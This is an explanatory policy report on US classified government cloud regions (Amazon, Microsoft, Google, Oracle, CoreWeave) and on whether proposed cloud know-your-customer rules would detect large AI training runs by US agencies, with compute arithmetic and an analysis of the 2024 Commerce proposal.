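# Classified government cloud regions and cloud know-your-customer rules

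## What are classified cloud regions, and what are cloud know-your-customer rules for?

A classified cloud region is a group of data centers that a commercial provider runs separately from its public cloud, for work on secret or top-secret government data. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all run such regions for the United States. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to verify who its customers are and keep records of them. Banks have followed such rules for decades. In the 2020s, US officials and researchers proposed them for companies that rent out computing power, partly to learn who is training powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The two subjects overlap when, for example, an intelligence agency rents several thousand AI chips in a top-secret region and spends three months training a large model on them. The question is then who outside the agency would learn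 of the training.

The cloud provider knows at least roughly how its chips are used, because it owns them and has to charge for them. Whether anyone else knows depends on rules written mostly with other customers in mind.

### Regions, air gaps and accreditation

The cloud service that matters for training is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage and networks and run their own software on them. The customer does not manage the hardware, but it chooses the operating system and programs, so it can train a model of its own design. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, has proposed a rule on identifying cloud customers. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), defines IaaS broadly enough to include free trials and entire servers dedicated to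 one customer. Someone who types questions into a finished model over the internet is using software as a service, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) leaves out of its account of companies that provide computing power.

Cloud providers divide their clouds into regions, and customers address each region as a single unit. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes its Top Secret cloud as several regions, set far apart so that work can continue if one fails, with "complete physical and network isolation" and round-the-clock support from US citizens who hold security clearances. Its users include civilian agencies, research centers and private companies, as well as intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. A customer in a top-secret region may therefore be a contractor, which can matter a good deal for know-your-customer rules.

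This kind of isolation is called an air gap. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* gives the strict definition, in which an air-gapped computer has no outside connection and people carry data to it on a USB drive or something similar. A cloud region cannot be that isolated because its customers have to reach it, and AWS offers dedicated links from suitable networks on customers' own premises. An air-gapped region is therefore one with no network connection to the public internet or to the provider's commercial cloud. As a result, usage records made inside the region do not reach the company's ordinary systems unless somebody deliberately moves them.

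The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage its disclosure could do to national security. To see it, a person needs a clearance at the matching level and a work reason. Before a cloud provider's data centers can hold such information, a government official has to accredit them, which means formally deciding that the system is secure enough for data of a given classification. AWS cites Intelligence Community Directive 503 as the basis for its Top Secret cloud. For its Secret cloud it also cites Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's cloud authorization level for data up to Secret. Accreditation is a judgment of how well a region protects secrets, and the official need not consider the size of the models that customers train there.

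### How a banking rule came to the cloud

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to keep records and report certain transactions. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act later added the identity checks that people now go through when they open an account. According to the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, these checks have applied to every new account since October 1, 2003. Each bank must have a written Customer Identification Program (CIP). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the bank must collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. It must then verify enough of this information, through documents or other means, to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It must keep the identifying information for five years after the account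 closes. The program must also specify when the bank should refuse an account, close one, or report suspicious activity to the government.

The FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, excludes "governmental entities" from the definition of a customer, along with regulated financial institutions and certain publicly traded companies. This is reasonable if the rules are meant to catch people hiding behind false names, because a bank has little to learn about a government department's identity, but it would make less sense if they were meant to find out what customers are doing.

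Cloud know-your-customer rules could run into the same enforcement problems as banking rules. According to Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion, as customers split up cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

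The idea entered AI policy because the largest models need tens of thousands of specialized chips, and few developers can afford to own that many. Most rent them from a small number of companies. Heim and colleagues compare these companies to airlines, which check passengers' identities on the state's behalf. They write that a provider could protect developers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers claim, and cut off those who break the rules.

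Record-keeping looks the easiest, since a provider already knows from its billing which customer used which chips and for how long. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell a large training job from other heavy use without reading the customer's code. A provider could not establish what data went into the model, or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, without access to the customer's code and data. These are judgments about feasibility, and Heim and colleagues list making workload classification robust against evasion as future work.

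### Counting a training run

The 2024 proposal counts as a training run any process in which an AI model uses computing power to learn from data. Taken literally, that covers a student's exercise on a laptop, so any rule about large runs also needs a measure of size. The usual one is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP counts the work done in the whole run. FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed: the number of such operations that a chip or a cluster of chips can perform each second. The two are related as follows:

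total FLOP = number of chips × FLOPS per chip × seconds × share of top speed actually reached

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. Real training never keeps every chip fully busy, and at 40 percent of top speed the same run takes about 29 days. Half as many chips would take twice as long to reach the same total. The provider can calculate a ceiling on the FLOP from its bill, which lists the number and type of chips and the hours, but it has to estimate the share of top speed. The ceiling may also be well above the training run's actual FLOP, since Egan and Heim estimate that trial runs and refinements can bring a developer's total use to two to four times the compute (computing power) of the training itself.

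Thresholds use FLOP because the total roughly indicates how capable the finished model will be and can be counted before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for FLOP over tests of dangerous abilities because such tests cannot catch dangers nobody has thought to look for. The paper advocates a worldwide mechanism for halting large training runs, and one of its authors comes from the campaign group PauseAI, but the case for FLOP does not depend on that aim. The paper acknowledges that the main weakness of a fixed threshold is that it becomes outdated. As training methods improve, developers can produce the same ability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models fall below the threshold. The paper suggests that an expert panel revise the figure whenever a model matches earlier performance with less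 compute.

### Foreign abuse and frontier training

Two quite different purposes stand behind cloud KYC, and much of the confusion over classified regions comes from running them together.

The Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules in 2024 to stop foreigners from abusing American cloud services. According to its Bureau of Industry and Security, foreign hackers rent US servers, use them for theft or espionage, and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. Foreign resellers may keep no record of who the hackers are. A January 2021 executive order directed Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers. An October 2023 order directed it to also require a report when a foreign person uses a US provider to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. Under the proposal, providers would collect basic details from every prospective customer, but they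 would not have to verify the identity of American customers unless the account involves a foreign owner or reseller.

The US remote-access rule of November 2026 is related but concerns export control. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for a data center that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, or their subsidiaries, access to more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the measure of chip performance in US export controls, so the rule limits the capacity of the rented hardware, whereas a FLOP threshold limits the total computation performed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power as a service, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government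 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The other purpose is to let a government know when anyone is training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models. Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI when Egan and Heim developed the idea into a scheme in 2023, and their paper is the usual starting point on the subject. They also wanted to close the gap in export controls, but they argued that the same checks would warn officials of sudden AI advances at home and give them a way to verify American companies' safety promises.

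Their threshold would start at about the FLOP used to train the leading models at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which they estimated cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have crossed it. They wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. Providers would track each customer's accumulated use, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The checks would cover the company's directors and ultimate owners and, in general terms, what it wants the compute for.

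Providers would then report customers that fit a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Egan and Heim suggest markers such as being on a sanctions or export-control list, having strong links to a country of concern, using money from an unclear source, and requesting far more compute than current leading models use. Officials in a new Commerce unit could order a provider to suspend or end service to a customer that broke the rules, and could fine providers that ignored their duties.

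Egan and Heim do not discuss government agencies as customers. They mention the Defense Department as a department that Commerce should consult. Most of their markers would not flag a US intelligence agency, because it is on no sanctions list, its money comes from Congress, and its leadership has no foreign ties that a cloud company would find. Only the size of the request might trigger a report.

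They acknowledge other gaps in the scheme. Smaller specialized models, some of which already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, would fall below the threshold. A provider might not be able to tell training from heavy everyday use of a finished model, and some sell "confidential computing" designed to prevent them from seeing a customer's data. Customers could hide behind shell companies or spread a project over several providers, which antitrust law might stop from sharing information. Covering developers that use their own chips might require separate legal authority, and the scheme did not cover running models after training.

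The difference between the two purposes was clear by 2024, when Heim and colleagues observed that the American plans covered only foreign customers and proposed that providers also record and validate domestic customers that use compute at frontier scale. An American agency using a top-secret region is a domestic customer, so the planned reports would leave it out. That omission is consistent with Commerce's purpose, but it may be a serious failure for someone who wants the government or the public to know about every very large training run.

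### What "blind spot" can mean

The phrase covers at least three situations. First, a rule may not apply. For example, if a reporting duty covers only foreign customers, a provider can legally file nothing about an American agency. Second, a rule may apply but be unenforceable, for instance because the regulator's inspectors lack the clearance to enter the region or read the provider's logs. Third, a fact such as the size of a particular run may be unknown to every overseer, whatever the rules require.

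A run could fall outside every KYC rule and still be known to the agency's inspector general and to the congressional committee that funds it. Conversely, a provider might file a complete and accurate report, including the customer's name and the FLOP count, with an official who has no way of finding out what the model is for.

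## Which classified regions exist, and could a large model be trained in one?

Gaps in the rules matter more if a classified region has enough chips for a very large training run. Providers publish a fair amount about which regions exist, because they want agencies to use them, but very little about how many AI chips the regions contain.

### The regions

Amazon has run classified regions the longest. According to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026), it signed a $600 million contract with the CIA in 2013 to supply cloud services to all 18 US intelligence agencies. Its first Top Secret region opened the following year. AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* lists the later steps: a Secret region in 2017, a second Top Secret region announced in 2021, and a second Secret region, Secret-West, planned for 2025. AWS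 announced the launch of Secret-West at its annual conference that year. The Army's chief information officer welcomed Secret-West as a backup site for combat software, so a second region does not necessarily increase the number of chips available to one training run.

Until 2026, defense contractors generally had to build their own computing facilities for the classified systems they owned. On June 30 of that year, Amazon opened AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets contractors run those systems on Amazon's machines. Amazon offers the service to members of the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government supervises private organizations that handle classified information. Members include companies, federally funded research centers and some university laboratories. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency must approve each customer, which then connects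 over a private line from its own secure premises. The weapons maker Northrop Grumman was the first to use the service, which runs in Secret-East. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quotes an Amazon vice president as saying that contractors now have access to the same Secret regions as the Pentagon.

NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud environment built with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons design. NNSA will use it for its first projects under the Genesis Mission, a presidential program to speed up science with AI. The announcement does not include a figure for computing power.

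Microsoft announced Azure Government Secret in October 2017 and opened two regions for private preview in April 2019. By March 2020 the service had three regions and an IL6 accreditation, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503* (2020). Microsoft's *Azure Government for national security* describes the three regions as more than 500 miles apart. Azure Government Top Secret followed in August 2021 with more than 60 services, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*. It has "multiple geographically separate regions", but Microsoft does not say how many.

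Oracle (2020) announced its National Security Regions for Secret and Top Secret work, and Oracle (2022) reported that the Defense Department had authorized them for Top Secret missions and for special access programs, which restrict information even among people with the right clearance. Oracle says it runs ten regions for the US government and its customers (Edwards, 2026). That figure includes unclassified regions, so it is only an upper limit on the number of classified ones. In March 2026, three months before Amazon opened its contractor service, Oracle introduced an isolated environment where several defense contractors can work together on classified programs.

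For classified work, Google offers Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped (formerly Google Distributed Cloud Hosted), which agencies run themselves. Google Cloud announced in April 2024 that the product could host Top Secret and Secret missions for the intelligence agencies and Top Secret missions for the Defense Department (*Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*). The department authorized it at IL6 a year later, according to Palmer (2025), a Google vice president.

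The newest entrant, CoreWeave, specializes in renting AI chips, and its customers include leading AI developers. On July 30, 2026, it announced a plan with Leidos, a large national security contractor, to offer AI cloud services in data centers accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the secure premises where people handle the most sensitive intelligence (CoreWeave, 2026). Model training is the first intended use listed. CoreWeave would supply the computing platform. According to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026), Leidos would handle accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and fitting the service to each agency's work. The companies name no site, size or opening date, and they say deployment will depend on mission needs and federal funding priorities. The announcement is only a statement of intent,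 but it suggests that both companies expect agencies to want training capacity.

| Region or product | Opened | Level | Operator | AI services | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Top Secret-East and Top Secret-West | 2014; second region announced 2021 | Top Secret | Amazon, with cleared US citizens | SageMaker AI, Bedrock, Nvidia and Trainium chips under the 2025 expansion plan | Number of chips |
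| Amazon Secret-East and Secret-West | 2017; 2025 | Secret | Amazon | The same services under the 2025 expansion plan | Number of chips |
| Amazon Secret Cloud for Industry, in Secret-East | June 2026 | Secret | Amazon, for contractors | Generative AI, machine learning, high-performance computing | Chips open to contractors |
| Microsoft Azure Government Secret, three regions | Preview 2019; IL6 by 2020 | Secret | Microsoft, with cleared US citizens | Azure Machine Learning, OpenAI models, Nvidia H200 chips | Number of chips |
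| Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret | 2021 | Top Secret | Microsoft, with US citizens | Azure Machine Learning, OpenAI models, Nvidia H200 chips | Number of regions and chips |
| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Authorized 2024; IL6 in 2025 | Secret and Top Secret | The customer agency | Gemini models, Workbench, Pipelines, servers with graphics chips (IL6 list) | Number of installations and chips |
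| Oracle National Security Regions | Announced 2020; Top Secret authorization 2022 | Secret and Top Secret | Oracle, with cleared employees | Data-science services for training, graphics chips | Number of classified regions and chips |
| CoreWeave with Leidos | Planned, July 2026 | SCIF-accredited | CoreWeave and Leidos | Training, fine-tuning, evaluation, deployment | Site, size, opening date |

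Most of these dates mark an announcement or an authorization, and a region may have started work for some customers earlier or later.

### How isolation works

A commercial cloud customer can usually log in from anywhere and use the same account in Virginia and Frankfurt. Classified regions don't allow this. Amazon groups its regions into partitions, each with its own identity system, which controls who may log in and what they may do. AWS's *Partitions* calls the division a "hard boundary", and features that copy data or link networks between regions work only within a partition. The guide's examples are the unclassified GovCloud and the Chinese regions, but the classified regions also have their own partitions, known as the ISO partitions. Prowler, which makes a tool that checks Amazon accounts for security mistakes, warns that these partitions are air-gapped and that its tool has no built-in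 way to scan them.

Microsoft's classified clouds have their own data centers and fiber, separate from the commercial network, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021). Customers reach them through the government's classified networks or over private lines. Oracle's regions connect only to networks that the government specifies, such as SIPRNet, which carries Secret traffic, and JWICS, which carries Top Secret traffic. According to Oracle (2024), the regions also have no link to the company's internal networks.

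Every provider needs a way to bring software into a classified region, which would soon be insecure and out of date without updates. Oracle sends new versions of its cloud software from a less classified network to a more classified one through controlled gateways called cross-domain solutions. Moving data out is more restricted, and is allowed only if the customer authorizes it and someone removes the classified content. Oracle's public description does not discuss usage records specifically, but if this rule covers records of how many chips a customer used, Oracle could not give them to an outside regulator without the customer's authorization.

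The same gateways can carry finished AI models. In January 2026 Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 available in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026). OpenAI had already trained the model elsewhere. Microsoft similarly encourages customers to develop software at a lower classification and then deploy it at a higher one.

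Providers also have to staff the regions with people the government trusts. Oracle's engineers work from dedicated operations centers that only cleared personnel may enter, and they handle support requests through a ticketing system on the classified networks. Oracle therefore has employees who can see at least the load on its machines, although their clearances restrict what they may tell colleagues outside.

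Amazon must also measure usage inside the region, because it tells contractors that they will pay only for what they use. Some total must then reach the company's accountants for billing. The companies' public descriptions do not explain how that happens, or whether the total separates AI chips from storage.

### When the customer runs the equipment

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own the machines in their classified regions and decide which customer gets which ones. With Google's air-gapped product, agencies instead run Google's cloud software in their own secure facilities. The product lets them "host, control, and manage their infrastructure and services", according to Intelligence Community News' *Google Public Sector announces Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*.

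The software includes most of what a small cloud company would need. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which covers the parts authorized at IL6, lists servers with graphics chips, an identity system, usage quotas, audit logs, capacity management and billing reports. An agency with this product can measure how much computing each of its teams uses, and the measurements stay on equipment that the agency controls. Google knows what it supplied, but it may not know whether the agency used the chips for three months of training or left them idle unless the contract requires someone to report back.

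This matters for any rule addressed to cloud providers, because such a rule depends on there being a company between the customer and the hardware. In a region run by Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, there is one, and a regulator could at least question it. With the Google product, the agency is both the customer and the operator. Contractors that still run classified work in their own buildings are in much the same position.

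The CoreWeave plan would fall between these arrangements, with one company supplying the platform and another handling accreditation and cyber operations. The announcement does not say which company would keep the usage records.

### What is known about training

Most of what these companies advertise for classified use involves running finished models. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, to put advanced AI on its IL6 networks and on a higher tier, Impact Level 7. Edwards describes these agreements in terms of deployment, with the models meant to combine data and help officers make decisions.

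Training tools are also available. FedScoop reported that Microsoft's Top Secret cloud gained Azure Machine Learning, a service for building and training models, in the same batch of approvals as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Oracle tells national security customers that they can "build and train your own models" and offers them graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI training. No service on Google's IL6 list has training in its name, but the list includes a workbench for writing code, a tool for chaining jobs together and servers with GPUs, which engineers could use to run their own training code.

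Training a large model also requires fast links between chips, because the model does not fit on one chip and the chips must exchange partial results many times a second. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025) announced Nvidia's H200 chips in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, eight to a machine. Each chip has its own 400-gigabit-per-second connection to chips in other machines. Microsoft says customers can build deployments of "up to thousands of GPUs", but it has not said how many H200s it has installed at either classification level.

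Amazon announced the largest expansion in November 2025, when it said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, with construction to begin in 2026. Amazon expects the investment to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity and to widen access to SageMaker AI, its service for training and adapting models, and Trainium, its own AI chip. At the end of June 2026, the vice president in charge still called the 1.3 gigawatts a goal.

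The 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity is for Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, and Amazon has not published the split. GovCloud holds sensitive government data but is unclassified. Nearly all of the new capacity could go there, which would leave the classified regions much as they are. Reports that describe all of it as a classified AI build-out go beyond what Amazon has said.

The clearest public evidence of training on secret data is a Pentagon plan that MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 and The Decoder summarized in *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. AI companies would place a copy of an existing model in an accredited data center and train it further on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with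 a clearance. Officials wanted to first test how well the method worked on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

Citing a US defense official, MIT Technology Review reported that plans to train large language models directly on classified data were under discussion. It called this the first known indication that model developers might do so. Models already in use on classified networks, including some that helped analyze targets in Iran, could read secret documents but had not been trained on them. The report does not show that any training on classified data has taken place.

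In September 2026 the trade press reported on military-tuned versions of commercial models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes officials who had used them on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified general AI platform. Her article does not describe the tuning or suggest that the models learned from classified data.

### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

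The Pentagon plan describes fine-tuning, in which engineers take a finished model and continue its training on a smaller, specialized set of data. Training from scratch starts with a model that knows nothing. The two can differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more, and a common approximation shows why:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. The factor of six comes from each parameter taking part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter.

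Training a model with one trillion parameters from scratch on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on ten billion tokens of intelligence reports, which is several billion words, takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand H100 chips, the predecessor of the H200, could do that in under two days at 40 percent of top speed, so any classified region with a thousand linked chips is big enough for this kind of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, another kind of further training in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from its successes, can use far more computing power because the model has to generate all those attempts.

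The providers' announcements, the account of the Pentagon plan and the September reporting on military-tuned models do not mention anyone training a large model from scratch in a classified region. This is limited evidence that it has not happened, because companies seldom describe what a particular intelligence customer does with their products, and an agency that had trained such a model would probably have classified the fact.

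These runs are also likely to be rare because most of the text that goes into a large model is public, so an agency gains little secrecy by processing it in an expensive classified region. It can instead bring in a commercial model through a controlled gateway and fine-tune it on secret data, as the Pentagon proposes. Training from scratch would make sense if the agency had an enormous amount of classified data, wanted a design unlike anything on the market, did not trust a model that an outside company had trained, or wanted to hide that it was training a model at all.

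The air gap itself would not prevent a training run. At about four bytes per token, the 17 trillion tokens in the example take up roughly 70 terabytes, which fits on a few large disk drives.

### How many chips a large run would take

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a recurring threshold in American rules on frontier models, would need about 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it reaches 40 percent of that speed in practice, it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts.

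| Run size (90 days) | H100-class chips | Power | Share of 1.3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 0.35% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | 3.5% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 160,000 | 225 MW | 17% |

The 1.3 gigawatts is the only published figure about government regions, and it is a target. The others are general assumptions about chips. The speed is close to the H100's maximum for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The 40 percent is the least certain, since it depends on the model and how well the engineers keep the chips busy. At 30 percent the 10²⁶ run would need about 43,000 chips and 60 megawatts, and at 50 percent about 26,000 chips and 36 megawatts. The H100 itself draws up to 700 watts, so the 1.4 kilowatts allows another 700 watts for everything around it. Newer chips generally do more work per watt, which would reduce the power needed. In all these cases, the 10²⁶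 run would need less than 5 percent of Amazon's planned total.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for Microsoft's classified clouds. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory. If "thousands of GPUs" means up to 10,000 in one deployment, a customer could complete at most about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would occupy all 10,000 chips for more than nine months, which is possible if the chips are installed and nobody else needs them.

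Amazon's plan would make the larger runs easier if enough of the capacity went to classified regions, but comparing a run's power needs with the full 1.3 gigawatts makes the run look easier to accommodate than it would be. Amazon has two Top Secret, two Secret and two GovCloud regions. If it spread the new capacity evenly over the six, each would receive about 217 megawatts, enough for four runs of 10²⁶ at once but slightly too little for one of 5 × 10²⁶. Each region also consists of several separate data center sites, and keeping chips working together is much harder across sites than within one building. Other customers would be using the same machines too, and an agency might have to reserve a large part of a region for three months.

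Amazon may divide the capacity unevenly. A single site in a Top Secret region with 50 megawatts of linked chips would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and it would use less than 4% of the announced total.

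## Would the proposed US cloud know-your-customer rule apply when the customer is a US agency?

The rule would almost certainly not apply to a US agency, because the 2024 proposal covers only cloud accounts in which a foreign person has an interest. Whether the account is in a classified or air-gapped region makes no difference. The proposal has no exemption for classified work that the Commerce Department could delete, so the department would have to extend the rule to domestic customers to cover an intelligence agency's training run.

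Commerce has not finalized the proposed rule, so no provider has to follow it today. The proposal is still useful for examining whether such a rule would apply to a US agency, because it defines an account, a customer, an owner and a US person.

### What cloud providers would have to do

The Commerce Department's proposed rule combines requirements from two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, covered identity checks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added the training reports and extended the identity checks to customers of foreign resellers. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the proposed rule's text on its page *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*.

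Section 7.302 would require every US provider to have a written Customer Identification Program. The provider would first have to work out whether a prospective customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The provider would collect foreign customers' and foreign beneficial owners' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and intended places of use. It would also log the IP address, date and time of each login. Before opening the account, it would have to verify the customer's identity to the "reasonable belief" standard that banks follow.

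The provider would keep these records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, compared with five years for a bank. The 2021 order also listed national identification numbers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped them from the proposal because it considered them unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

Each provider would certify its program to Commerce every year. The certification form covers the number of customers, the number of foreign accounts the provider could not verify, and the tools it uses to detect large training runs. Commerce could demand a copy of the program within ten days and request an audit. Civil penalties could reach the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years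 in prison.

Section 7.306 would let the Secretary of Commerce exempt a provider, a foreign reseller, or a particular type of account or customer. To apply, a provider would submit a written plan, approved by its board or a senior manager, for detecting and stopping abuse. Before granting an exemption, the Secretary would consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Cooperating with law enforcement would count in the provider's favor, as would belonging to an industry group that develops shared detection tools.

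Commerce could conceivably exempt accounts in classified regions, since those regions must already meet strong security requirements to be accredited. An exemption would cover only the identity checks. The proposal expressly requires exempt providers to keep filing the training reports and leaves them subject to the penalties. Commerce therefore did not treat good security practices as a substitute for knowing about large foreign training runs.

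### Reports on training runs

Section 7.308 would require a provider to report every "covered transaction". This means a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. In one of the proposal's examples, a foreign company signs an agreement to train such a model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them for training. A transaction can also become reportable partway through, if changes in the training procedure give the provider reason to think the model will be more capable than planned.

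The provider would have to file within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of having "knowledge" of it. Commerce took its definition of knowledge from the export control rules. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider that rented 30,000 linked AI chips to one foreign customer for three months would struggle to claim that it lacked knowledge because it had never read the customer's code. Foreign resellers would have 15 days to report to their American supplier, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

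The first part of the report identifies the foreign person, with much the same details as the identity check plus the ultimate beneficial owner. The rest describes the training run:

- the estimated number of computational operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the model of the main AI chip;
- policies for storing the model's weights (its trained parameters) and controlling access to them;
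- any security incident in the past four years that exposed weights or source code, or did other serious damage.

Commerce could ask for more information, and the provider would have another 15 days to answer. None of the listed fields expressly covers the model's purpose or any tests for dangerous abilities.

The proposal does not include a FLOP threshold. A model would count as large if it met technical conditions that Commerce would publish later in interpretive rules and update as the technology changed. The bureau said only that the conditions might include the compute used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The law firm Morrison Foerster observed in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover transactions involving every sufficiently large model. Commerce does not appear to have issued any interpretive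 rules, and it would have had little reason to, since the regulation they would explain does not yet exist.

Executive Order 14110 contained a stopgap for the period before Commerce decided which models would qualify. Until then, a model would qualify only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in one data center with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second and links between machines faster than 100 gigabits per second. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 H100-class chips, whose combined peak speed is about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, less than a third of the order's threshold. A customer could therefore have passed the training threshold on a cluster too small to qualify. The stopgap ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

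### Air gaps and secrecy in the proposed text

The classified regions of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle fit the proposal's broad definition of IaaS, since customers there run their own software on rented machines. A provider might make the weak argument that virtual machines on a classified network fall outside the definition because they are not accessible over the internet. The word "internet" appears in the definition only once, in the description of virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer, and these are just one example of what the term includes. Another example is whole servers dedicated to one customer, which are listed with no mention of the internet, and a customer training a large model would probably rent whole servers anyway.

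The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted a broad definition so that the rule could cover the many kinds of service that foreign hackers use. It even included content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. The Bureau could easily have excluded air-gapped services but did not. The location of the machines would not prevent the rule from applying either, because a product counts as American if a US person owns it or if it operates on US territory.

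Google's air-gapped product is a harder case. The bureau's explanation describes IaaS as a service in which the customer contracts with a third party to use hardware the customer does not manage. An agency that runs Google's software in its own facility manages the hardware, at least day to day. Google would probably have sold it equipment and software rather than a cloud service, so the arrangement would fall outside the definition. This would be because the agency controls the machines. It could connect them to the internet and still fall outside the rule.

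The proposal contains no provision on classified contracts, customers or information. The closest is a clause at the end of Executive Order 13984, under which nothing in the order prohibits or restricts authorized intelligence, military or law enforcement activities, or other national security work. A provider could cite this clause if Commerce demanded records about an intelligence customer, but requiring a cloud company to keep records would not obviously restrict the agency's activities. The provider's argument would be stronger if Commerce told it to close the account or disclose what the agency was doing. The clause is not a secrecy exemption, because it would protect unclassified military projects as well as secret ones.

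The definition of "malicious cyber-enabled activities" similarly excludes activities that US law authorizes, so an American agency's lawful hacking is not malicious under the proposal. This may not settle a model's status, because the test for a model is whether its abilities *could* serve a malicious purpose.

If a classified account did fall under the rule, some of the details required of the provider, such as where the customer works from or the dates of a training run, might themselves be classified. The proposal sets up no channel for classified reports. It leaves the form of reports for Commerce to prescribe and provides for exemption requests by email. The omission suggests that the proposal was written without Top Secret regions in mind, since anyone expecting filings from them would probably have planned for classified reports.

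### Whether a federal agency is a US person

Section 7.302(d) takes American agencies outside the rule. Once a provider determines that a customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons, "this subpart will not apply" to the account. The subpart includes both the identity checks and the training reports. The training reports would not apply anyway, since a covered transaction must be by, for or on behalf of a foreign person.

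Treating a federal agency as a US person is an inference, because the proposed rule's definitions don't mention government agencies. The rule defines US persons as US citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under US law, and any person located in the United States. It defines an entity as a partnership, association, trust, corporation or similar body, or any "other organization". A bank examiner's manual, by contrast, expressly excludes governmental entities from the customers a bank must identify.

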